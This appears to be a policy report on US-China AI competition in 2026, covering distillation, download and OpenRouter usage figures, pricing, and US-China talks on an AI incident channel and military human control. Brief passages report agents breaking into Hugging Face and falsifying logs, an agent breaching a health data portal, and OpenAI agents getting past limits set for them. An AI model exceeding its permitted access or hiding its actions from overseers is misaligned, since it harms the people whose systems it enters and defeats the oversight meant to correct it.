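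A model trained on another model's outputs can surpass it. Interconnects notes that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was once ahead of the larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well. Chinese developers could therefore surpass the best American models if American development paused, though probably more slowly than their recent progress suggests.

The more American officials attribute China's progress to distillation, the less reason they have to expect China to race ahead if American developers pause. This is a difficulty for officials who oppose slowing down.

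The effect would also depend on whether the Americans slowed training or releases. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not available to the general public. Holding back new models would therefore deprive Chinese developers of better models to learn from, even if American laboratories kept training. A limit on training that left the best existing models on sale would give Chinese developers more time to learn from them. Better defences against distillation would probably lengthen the American lead, but China's remaining progress would depend less on American releases, so a later American slowdown would do less to slow China.

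## Who uses Chinese models: downloads, traffic and company reports

Chinese models lead American ones in open-weight downloads and in the amount of text developers send through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. American companies have far more revenue and more chatbot users. The results differ because each measure covers a different group of users, and none covers everyone.

### Downloads on Hugging Face

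In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) made the most careful count of downloads, using Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and ignored models with fewer than 200 downloads. They also left out downloads of models more than a year old, because many of those come from software that repeatedly fetches the same files. For example, vLLM, a program for running models, automatically downloads a small, outdated model during its own tests.

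By this count, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads of models released in the year to August 2025, and American developers had 15.8%. Individuals and international online groups accounted for more than half, partly because some of them repackage other people's models.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covered only about 1,500 leading language models and counted every request for a model's files, including repeat requests from the same user. On this measure, Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025. By March 2026 they had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, 56% of the total, compared with 723 million for American models. Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share of all downloads over the previous year at 41%.

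The lead has grown since. In the first seven months of 2026, Hugging Face recorded 2.045 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models, 418 million of Google's and 227 million of Meta's. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported that Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion Qwen downloads over six months. Alibaba's figure includes downloads from other websites, according to eWeek's *Alibaba's Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google*. Hugging Face's figure is more trustworthy because Alibaba did not produce it, but it leaves out downloads from ModelScope, Alibaba's own model-sharing site.

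Whether Qwen ranks above DeepSeek depends on how downloads are counted. Longpre and colleagues gave DeepSeek 9.6% of downloads and Qwen 4.6%. Lambert and Brand found that Qwen had 942 million downloads by March 2026, while DeepSeek had 128 million in January. The two studies cover different periods and models, but repeated automatic downloads probably explain much of why their rankings differ. Qwen has many small models, which are cheap to run and convenient for automated tests. Its smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had 108 million downloads by May 2026, compared with 24.8 million for DeepSeek-R1, the most downloaded of the very large models.

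American developers still do well with some larger models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads by May, about six times as many as the runner-up in its size class.

Models can account for a large share of downloads but a small share of use. If each of the 108 million downloads of the smallest Qwen3 model led to 100,000 tokens of work, or about 75,000 words, the total would be 10.8 trillion tokens. OpenRouter handled that many in under nine hours in late November. Many automated tests would use far fewer than 100,000 tokens. The closed models behind ChatGPT and Claude cannot be downloaded, so download counts miss all of their use.

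Downloads can also understate use, because a company may download a model once and then serve millions of customers from its own servers.

### Models built on Chinese models

The number of derivatives, which are models made by altering another model, is a closer measure of use because making one takes some effort. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models in August 2026 and 82,506 of Google's models, as quoted by Constellation Research. Developers had added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day since January. Alibaba again claimed a much higher total, more than 300,000. By Lambert and Brand's count, Chinese models were the base for 70% of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023.

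Most Qwen derivatives are adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that adjust a model for a particular task or style. They make up 94,320 of the 134,553 Qwen derivatives in a table published by Hugging Face. The table lists fewer fine-tuned versions of Qwen (28,908) than of Google's models (32,433), so Qwen's overall lead comes from adapters. Adapters can be useful, but hobbyists make them as well as companies, and the count doesn't show how many people use each one.

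The USCC describes a loop in which adoption leads to better models. Published derivatives of Qwen could contribute to this loop, because Alibaba can study what other developers changed. But a company can run Qwen privately without sending Alibaba any data, money or code, so much of the adoption may do little to improve the next model.

### Traffic through OpenRouter

OpenRouter lets developers send requests to models from many companies through one account, so its traffic measures use more directly than downloads do. Aubakirova and Midha (2025) studied more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic in *State of AI*. Chinese open-weight models rose from 1.2% of the traffic in late 2024 to a peak of nearly 30% in 2025, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (2025). Their average for the year was 13%. TechBriefly's *Alibaba's Qwen 3 surpasses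 600 million downloads* (2025) gave the 30% peak as a share of "global AI usage", although the figure covers only OpenRouter.

Traffic grew enormously in 2026. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) compared 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November with 7.18 trillion in a week a year earlier. Chinese models had led American ones for 30 weeks in a row. Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* and Global Times' *DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 model tops global weekly usage rankings* give figures for October. The last column here is what remains after subtracting the Chinese and American figures from the total:

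| Week ending | All tokens (trillions) | Chinese models | American models | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 October | 172 | 86.7 | 19.0 | 66.3 |
| 25 October | 188 | 93.5 | 22.5 | 72.0 |
| 22 November | 210 | 111.2 | 19.2 | 79.6 |

The November figures cover only the nine most used models, six Chinese and three American. Nobody assigned the remaining 38% of that week's traffic to a country, so Chinese models had at least 53% of all tokens and American models had between 9% and 47%. The October figures appear to be limited in the same way. News reports often compare the two middle columns, which leave out the unassigned traffic and make the Chinese lead look like almost six to one in November.

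*Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (The Dong-Ilbo, 2026) gives another count with a narrower gap. In the week to 11 October, Chinese models received about 48% of requests, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received 40.3%.

The Chinese lead widened again after 22 November. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor* reports that DeepSeek's most popular model processed 100 trillion tokens in a week, more than the next nine models combined. Aubakirova and Midha's whole study covered about that many. Chinese models handled roughly two-thirds of all traffic.

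In July, Chinese models processed about 58% of the tokens that American companies sent through OpenRouter, up from less than 10% in early 2025, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

But OpenRouter's customers are not typical. They are developers who chose a marketplace to compare models or switch between them, often to save money. A company that has settled on Claude can buy it from Anthropic or a cloud provider, and that traffic doesn't appear in OpenRouter's data. The data also leave out ChatGPT's users and models that companies run on their own machines. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's data but decided against it, because the platform has a limited set of users and models and is skewed towards models that are hard to get elsewhere.

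Free offers also raise the token counts. The third most used model in late October was a free version of MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Sinolytics, a research firm that follows China, attributed an earlier one-week jump of about 150% to free models from Tencent and Nvidia.

Users also switch models quickly. Meta had 37.4% of OpenRouter's open-model traffic in January 2025 and none by August. Xiaomi released a model in December 2025 and had 27.2% by January 2026. Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* notes that developers can change models on the platform without rewriting their applications. Chinese developers could therefore lose their lead within months, as quickly as they built it.

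### Where the money goes

Sacra, which researches private companies, estimated in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that OpenRouter's annualised revenue had reached $140 million by July. The marketplace keeps about 5% of what customers spend. If all its revenue came from that fee, customers were spending about $2.8 billion a year through it on all models. Nvidia sold more than 20 times that much to the largest cloud companies in one quarter.

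DeepSeek's record week brought in little money by comparison. DonanımHaber gives the model's average price on OpenRouter as $0.0094 per million input tokens (the text a user sends) and $0.65 per million output tokens (the text the model writes). If one token in twenty was output, the 100 trillion tokens cost users about $4 million.

The input price is so low partly because of caching. AI agents often resend the same long document or program with each request, and the host can reuse its earlier processing and charge much less for the repeated text. OpenRouter's total counts the repeated tokens in full, so it overstates how much new work the model did.

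Vercel, an American company that hosts websites and applications, publishes token and spending figures for its gateway to AI models. In June 2026, open-weight models accounted for 29% of tokens but less than 4% of spending, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). Anthropic's models accounted for 32% of tokens and 61% of spending, so customers paid at least 13 times as much per token for them as for open-weight models.

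They paid this premium mainly for work where mistakes have serious consequences. In May, Anthropic received 70–80% of spending on coding agents, back-office agents and tools that build applications, according to Vercel. DeepSeek gained most in consumer products such as personal assistants.

The gap in spending then narrowed. In July, open-weight models had 36% of tokens and nearly 9% of spending, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*. Even if all of those models were Chinese, both figures would be well below the Chinese models' 56% share of downloads. One month doesn't establish a trend, but the narrower gap suggests that some customers now pay for open-weight models for their quality as well as their low price.

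The wider market is just as lopsided, with the six leading Chinese firms earning about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. Low Chinese prices explain part of the gap, so revenue understates how much people use Chinese models, while token counts overstate it. Yicai Global, a Chinese outlet with no obvious reason to play down Chinese success, concludes that American and other foreign models remain highly competitive for valuable work and that Chinese developers struggle to make money from their traffic.

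### Chatbots by country

Outside China, consumers use Chinese models much less than developers do. ByteDance's chatbot has far fewer users than ChatGPT, and most of its users are in China. Alibaba's Qwen app reached 30 million monthly users by early December 2025, shortly after its launch.

A few countries are exceptions. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 89% of the chatbot market in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. It also estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, Russia, Belarus or Cuba, so DeepSeek's popularity there is weak evidence that people prefer it. Its popularity in Africa is stronger evidence, because American chatbots are available in most of the continent and DeepSeek's free service competes with them.

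These estimates cover 2025, before most of the growth in developers' use of Chinese models. Consumer use may not have grown similarly, because consumers usually choose an app by its brand and rarely see token prices.

### Companies and governments that use them

Airbnb is the best-known American user of Chinese models. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company "relies heavily" on Qwen and described the models as "very good", "fast" and "cheap", TechBriefly reported. He also said ChatGPT's tools for connecting to other applications were not quite ready. But Airbnb uses 13 models, including some from OpenAI.

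Some products are built on Chinese models without most of their users knowing. Cursor, an American company that makes a popular coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Programmers who choose Composer 2 deal only with Cursor, so a survey that asked them whether they used Chinese AI would probably miss this use.

Governments have also built on Chinese models. In 2025, AI Singapore, a programme backed by the Singaporean government, released a Qwen-based version of Sea-Lion, its model for Southeast Asian languages. It has also built versions on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, so using Qwen did not commit Singapore to Chinese technology.

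Chinese state media list a broader range of users, but their claims are harder to assess. Global Times reports that weather services in more than 40 countries use China's MAZU system for early warnings and that seven countries, including Pakistan and Ethiopia, have customised versions. MAZU's spread shows that China can export AI to governments, but MAZU is a forecasting service, so its spread is weak evidence of demand for Qwen or DeepSeek.

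Cloud companies, including American ones, make Chinese models easier to adopt. Microsoft and Amazon began offering DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, within days of it becoming famous. More than 40 companies now host DeepSeek's most popular model on OpenRouter. Alibaba also sells Qwen through its own cloud in Southeast Asia and Africa, which Rai describes as an advantage many of its rivals lack.

### Why they choose them

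Price is the most common reason for using Chinese models. In October, DeepSeek charged business customers as little as $0.15 per million input tokens. According to the Dong-A Ilbo, the same number of tokens costs $2 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, 13 times as much, and $4 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 27 times as much. The gap is even larger for output tokens. Sinolytics compared $0.28 per million for DeepSeek V4 Flash with $25 for Claude Opus 4.8.

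These comparisons somewhat overstate DeepSeek's price advantage, because they set its cheap Flash models against Anthropic's expensive Opus. When CAISI compared DeepSeek with a small American model in the spring, it found that the advantage was modest and sometimes disappeared. A cheaper model may also need more tokens or more attempts to finish a job. But many jobs, such as sorting customer messages or summarising documents, don't need the best model, and a tenfold difference in price matters to a business that processes billions of tokens.

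Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that companies were already moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones. American developers have since responded with cheaper models, and Nvidia offers Nemotron 3 Ultra for free. According to an analyst quoted by Global Times, DeepSeek raised the prices of its latest flagship models significantly in mid-August. Its traffic kept growing, which suggests that people don't use DeepSeek only because it is cheap, though most of the growth came from its cheaper Flash models.

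Privacy and control matter more to some users. A bank or hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines and keep its data there. It can also keep using the model if the developer raises prices, withdraws it or goes out of business. In the summer of 2026, the United States briefly banned overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5, and foreign companies that had built products on it had to find a substitute. The ban did not affect access to Qwen models that companies ran on their own servers.

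American open-weight models offer the same control, so control alone does not explain why people choose Chinese ones. Lambert and Brand found that the best Chinese open models overtook the best American open models on two rankings in late 2024 and stayed ahead. They argue that even a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in adoption, because people who want an open model tend to choose the best one available.

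Permissive licences also help Chinese models spread. Alibaba released most Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets companies use, change and sell the software, and DeepSeek released R1 under the similarly permissive MIT licence. Meta's Llama licence, by contrast, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission. Few companies are that large, but lawyers generally prefer a standard licence they already know. Some Chinese licences also have conditions, such as Moonshot's requirement that very large commercial users of Kimi K2 display the model's name.

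Language coverage matters most outside the richest countries. Alibaba said Qwen3 supported 119 languages and dialects. It also offers Qwen in many sizes, so a developer with one ordinary graphics card can adapt a small version to a local language. A closed model may work better in that language, but the developer can change it only in ways its owner allows.

### Bans and limits

Several governments have restricted DeepSeek, mainly because its app sends users' data to servers in China. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025. Taiwan barred government agencies from using the service. Australia banned it from federal government devices, and Texas and New York State banned it from state devices. South Korea's privacy regulator had downloads of the app suspended for about two months.

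These measures have probably done little to limit adoption by developers. They apply mostly to officials or to DeepSeek's own app, and a private company can still run DeepSeek's weights on an American cloud without sending data to China. Hosting the model there deals with the privacy problem but not with weaknesses in the model itself, such as how easily older DeepSeek models can be hijacked.

Suspicion also runs the other way. China's industry ministry alleged in 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had a "backdoor", according to Sinolytics.

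### Chinese developers that keep models closed

Chinese developers could limit foreign use of their models by no longer publishing weights, and some already withhold the weights of their best models. Alibaba has published more than 460 models but kept Qwen3-Max closed. ByteDance has published some smaller models but not the main ones behind its chatbot. Alibaba has also said that it wants to charge the heaviest users of its open models, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Charging would bring in some of the revenue Alibaba gives up by releasing weights for free, but it would also make Qwen less appealing to people who chose it partly because it was free.

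TNW sees the Chinese government as a bigger threat to Qwen's position than American competition, because Beijing has been considering limits on overseas access to the best Chinese models. The tiered release system that Cheung and Wang describe would have a similar effect.

Such curbs might reduce foreign use less than TNW expects. The Chinese models with the most traffic on OpenRouter are mainly cheap ones, such as DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash and Tencent's Hy4 Flash. Beijing could keep stronger models at home and still let developers export the cheap ones. Foreign companies would also keep any weights they had already downloaded, though newer models would make these less attractive. But developers who needed something better could switch to American open-weight models, and how quickly developers abandoned Llama suggests they would do so soon.

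## What the two governments have agreed in talks on AI

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI risks and to set up an incident channel. Trump and Xi had also endorsed human control of AI, though the two governments gave different descriptions of what that meant. None of their published texts limits how fast either country may develop AI. The agreements amount to a few sentences, so their exact wording matters, as does whether both governments published it.

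| Date and place | Result | Who put it on record | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | A first meeting, with no commitments | Both, separately | Exchange of views |
| Nov 2024, Lima | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both | Limit on a use |
| May 2026, Beijing | Governments to start talks on AI | Press reports | Exchange of views |
| 20 Sep 2026, New York | First AI dialogue under Trump | Both, briefly | Exchange of views |
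| 23–25 Sep 2026, Washington | A standing dialogue, and an incident channel still to be set up | Both | Exchange of views and incident notification |
| 10 Nov 2026, New York | Washington expects to exchange testing methods | US only | Shared testing practices, not yet agreed |
| 19 Nov 2026, Shenzhen | Humans involved in military decisions made with AI | US only, in an interview | Limit on a use, unconfirmed by China |

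### From Geneva to Beijing

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials met Chinese diplomats, and the two sides issued no joint statement. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised the "misuse of AI, including by the PRC". The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two governments did not hold a second round before President Biden left office.

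Biden and Xi agreed on something more specific when they met in Lima, Peru, that November. Both governments recorded "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is still the clearest limit on military AI that the two countries share, because it names one decision and both published it. It required little of either country, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine launch nuclear weapons and neither offered the other any way to check.

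Under Trump, AI returned to the agenda at the Beijing summit of May 2026. The two presidents discussed regulating AI and agreed to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). But the White House's fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI. It covers Iran, North Korea, rare earths, 200 Boeing aircraft, and at least $17 billion a year in purchases of farm products.

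*China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that Washington promoted deals, while Beijing promoted a doctrine. The White House may have left the plan to hold talks out of its account because it was not much of a deal.

Reuters reported in July that the talks would be held in September. According to Asia Times (2026), the main topics would be the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property. Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was pulling ahead, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference on 17 July. But Trump and Xi had agreed to hold talks two months before the conference, which counts against the claim about Shanghai.

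### A dialogue inside the trade talks

The first AI dialogue under Trump took place in New York on 20 September, as part of a round of trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer represented the United States. The report by the state news agency Xinhua, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covered AI in one sentence at the end: "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues."

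Four days later a spokesman for China's commerce ministry called it the two countries' first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That is true only if the earlier talks in Geneva are not counted. He said it fell "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", then in its eighth round. That round also covered tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and an extension of an earlier trade arrangement.

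Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to an Associated Press report in SecurityWeek, *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). The incident channel therefore seems to have begun as an American idea, and Beijing accepted it within a week.

Using the trade talks to discuss AI makes sense because the two governments already hold them often, and He and Bessent can take a proposal straight to their presidents. The 2024 AI talks, by contrast, had their own forum and stopped after one meeting.

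But tariff negotiators are not the people who would recognise a runaway AI agent. The trade talks have set up a specialist working group for at least one other subject, agriculture. Officials from both countries met in that group in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. Neither government has announced a similar group of AI specialists.

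The arrangement also exposes the AI talks to trade disputes. Washington issued its rule on renting chips three days before the Shenzhen summit, and China threatened countermeasures. China's suspension of its export bans on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to expire later that month, and the wider trade truce has a deadline in January, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Either side could show displeasure by cancelling an AI meeting, with little harm to its own economy. But Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen despite the chip rule, which is some evidence that the talks can survive such disputes.

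### What the Washington texts commit them to

The main American text is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet on Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reproduces its three sentences on AI. According to the fact sheet, the two countries established the dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange to take place "by November 2026", and "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

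The verbs differ because only the dialogue already existed. The two sides had met in New York that week. The channel was still a plan, and the fact sheet gives no date for opening it.

The Chinese wording is nearly the same, so the two governments appear to share an understanding of what they agreed in September. A caption to Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, describes an agreement to set up a communication channel for "AI-related incidents". It also describes a "China-US AI Dialogue" for exchanging views on "risks and benefits", with the next meeting due in November.

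American and Chinese accounts differ on what to call the technology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. But Caixin's caption and the Chinese accounts of the later Shenzhen meeting use the ordinary Chinese term for AI. The label itself matters little, but the difference shows that the White House is willing to announce an agreement that Chinese usage doesn't reflect, which is relevant to judging the military understanding.

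Both governments also said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The American text on AI doesn't mention testing, any restraint on developers, or intellectual property, although intellectual property was supposed to be a main topic and Chinese officials had discussed distillation with the Commerce Department in July.

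Trump did not want restraints on AI going into the summit. He wrote beforehand that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to ensure that "the development of AI is always under human control". This is compatible with rapid development, so Xi did not contradict Trump, but he did not endorse leaving AI as it was.

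According to VOA, Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could allow. Analysts who spoke to CBS News were more hopeful, because the summit had set up working groups that could stop disputes from escalating.

### How an incident channel would work

Suppose that an AI agent an American company is testing breaks into the network of a Chinese hospital. A working channel would involve roughly these steps:

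1. The company notices what the agent has done and reports it to the US government.
2. Officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to tell China about.
3. An American office contacts its Chinese counterpart, at any hour, and describes what the agent is doing and how to recognise it.
4. The Chinese office confirms that it has received the warning and passes it to the hospital and to the security services, so that they don't mistake the accident for an attack.
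5. The two offices stay in contact until someone stops the agent, and bring in their leaders if the danger grows.

The September texts show only that the two countries want something like step 3. Most of the rest is still undefined, including the duty to report. China's existing rules on cybersecurity incidents would probably cover the hospital case if a Chinese company were responsible, but not every kind of AI failure. The United States has no comparable federal requirement for AI developers.

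The White House has been pressing American companies to strengthen their internal controls instead. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the administration in September. At a meeting in early December, they agreed to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, which cites Reuters. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly, which could prevent some incidents, but the commitments Mediafax lists do not include telling the government when an incident occurs.

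Even a legal duty would help only if the company knew what had happened. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The victims of an incident may therefore be the first to notice it, and the first message on the channel may be a question from the country under attack.

It is equally unclear how serious an incident must be to prompt a call. The White House fact sheet refers to "SI incidents" without qualification, while Bessent has spoken of serious incidents and of incidents that could affect national security. These definitions could lead to very different numbers of calls. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm,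 such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Triolo's threshold would cover far more cases than Chan's. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A similar breach of a Chinese portal that harmed nobody would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. A low threshold gives more warning and practice, but it means admitting to more embarrassing failures.

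Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. An incident channel works much better for accidents, because a government that has ordered an attack will not report it. The channel might still help with attacks by criminals, if both governments would rather stop them than blame each other.

Nobody has publicly said who would answer the line. Triolo suggested technical staff at existing AI safety institutions or at new regulators. CAISI would be an obvious American candidate, but two of its heads left in 2026. What happens after an alert is also unclear, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), published two days before the Shenzhen meeting. Sisson said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

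The two sides would also have to decide how much to reveal. A useful warning might include how the agent got in and which weakness it exploited. That information could help the other country's hackers as well as its defenders. Triolo said that whether the channel lasts would depend on how the governments protect sensitive information.

Open-weight models make it harder to assign responsibility for reporting an incident. According to EconoTimes, Bessent wants each country to be able to alert the other quickly when one of its own models is involved in a serious incident. That works for a closed model, whose developer can see how people use it. But if someone in a third country modified a Qwen model and lost control of it, Alibaba might learn of the incident no earlier than anyone else. A rule based on where the model was running or where the damage occurred would cover more cases, but the two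 governments could report little about events in a country neither controls.

### The record of earlier hotlines

The lines that Washington and Beijing already have are closer precedents for the channel than the Cold War "red telephone", to which some people have compared it. The two countries agreed on a link between their leaders in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008. The equipment works, but China has often declined to talk during a crisis.

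Kurt Campbell, then the top White House official for Asia, said in 2021 that when the Americans had used the hotline with China, it had rung for hours in an empty room. China suspended several military channels in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina, China refused Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's request for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart. It agreed to restore the suspended channels only in November 2023.

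One common explanation is that Chinese officers cannot speak for the leadership until the leadership has decided what to say. Chinese strategists have also argued that reliable crisis lines would make American forces bolder near China's coast, because the Americans would count on the lines to defuse incidents.

The argument about boldness applies less to an AI accident, because a laboratory that loses control of an agent isn't testing China's resolve, and Beijing would gain nothing from learning about it later. The problem of authority still applies, because an agent can spread through a network in minutes, and a Chinese official who needed permission from superiors before confirming a warning might reply too late.

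A channel for AI incidents would therefore benefit from routine use. If technical staff exchanged reports on minor incidents every month, they would know each other, and a call would not itself be a political event. This is an argument for Triolo's lower threshold and for keeping the channel separate from the military ones, which Beijing has tended to cut when angry about something else.

### Testing before release

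Bessent set out a longer agenda on 10 November at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the United States expected to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times also quoted him as saying that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two sides should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

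China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner and called for more cooperation on trade, technology and cultural exchange. Phoenix TV's report, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), mentions no promise from him about testing. It also describes the incident channel as something Bessent still hoped to build with China, seven weeks after the leaders had agreed to it.

In Caixin, Abiri proposed that the next talks take up a more demanding subject, what developers must do before they release a system. If both countries adopted the same requirements, they would move from comparing methods to accepting a common rule. Such a rule could delay releases, but it would not be a pacing agreement in ChinaTalk's sense.

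### The military understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, after a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

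The two halves of that statement set different limits, one on "any" military decision and the other on "major" actions. A warship's missile defences may have to fire within seconds, without waiting for a person to approve each shot. Such a system would break the first limit but perhaps not the second. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike.

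A human who approves each strike may still have little part in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than an opponent can. Without clear limits on which decisions people must make, he said, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI's recommendations.

The Chinese account was much more general. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account does not mention limits on military systems. China also said both sides had promised greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability". VOA found no mention of the military understanding in written statements from either side.

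The simplest explanation for the difference is that the two leaders spoke broadly about human control and Bessent gave the conversation a military meaning. Xi may instead have accepted the military point in private but not wanted to publish it while his own forces were working out how to use AI. Bessent's account deserves some weight because he was with Trump at the start of the meeting, but only Beijing can confirm what it accepted.

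Compared with the nuclear statement of 2024, the Shenzhen understanding covers far more military activity but binds the two sides less. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Monitoring would be very difficult. Inspectors can count missiles, but a weapon that waits for human approval may differ from one that doesn't only in a software setting.

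### The November round and the Miami summit

The White House had promised another exchange "by November 2026". Taiwan's United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that both sides had confirmed the date as 27 November. It said officials were preparing the agenda and the list of participants as part of the trade consultations, both online and in person. Public reports up to 4 December do not establish whether the meeting took place, who attended or what came of it.

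The lack of any announcement a week after 27 November is mild evidence that the round was delayed. China's commerce ministry announced the agriculture group's meeting the day after it ended and confirmed September's AI dialogue within four days. But a short technical meeting with no result could easily go unreported.

The two governments may also count the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange. The Korea Times wrote that the White House's deadline seemed to refer to that meeting, and Bessent said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue. Caixin's caption of 24 November still described the next dialogue as due that month, but it may have repeated the September announcement. If Shenzhen was the second round, it produced a general promise of cooperation and an unwritten understanding, but the incident channel had not progressed since September.

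Trump and Xi plan to meet again in December at the G20 summit, which Trump is hosting at his Doral resort in Miami. Both leaders confirmed the meeting in September, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. It would be their fourth of 2026. The reports confirming it do not specify what they will discuss on AI, and the dispute over chips may take up much of the time. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Xi's team needed to "negotiate night and day" with the friendlier members of Trump's team before the summit.

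The most useful steps the two governments could take in Miami are modest ones, such as naming the offices that will run the incident channel, publishing a threshold and setting a date for a first test call. They could also put the military understanding in writing, even if it covered only a few kinds of decision. A limit on the pace of AI development looks much less likely. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology.

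## What governments and laboratories say about slowing down, and the pauses of 2026

In November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that he would not "control or stifle" AI. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had already called for slower progress, and OpenAI had twice stopped some of its training after its agents got past the limits set for them. The Chinese government wanted AI to stay under human control, but Chinese state media described the best-known American plan for slowing down as an attempt to contain China.

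### The employees' letter

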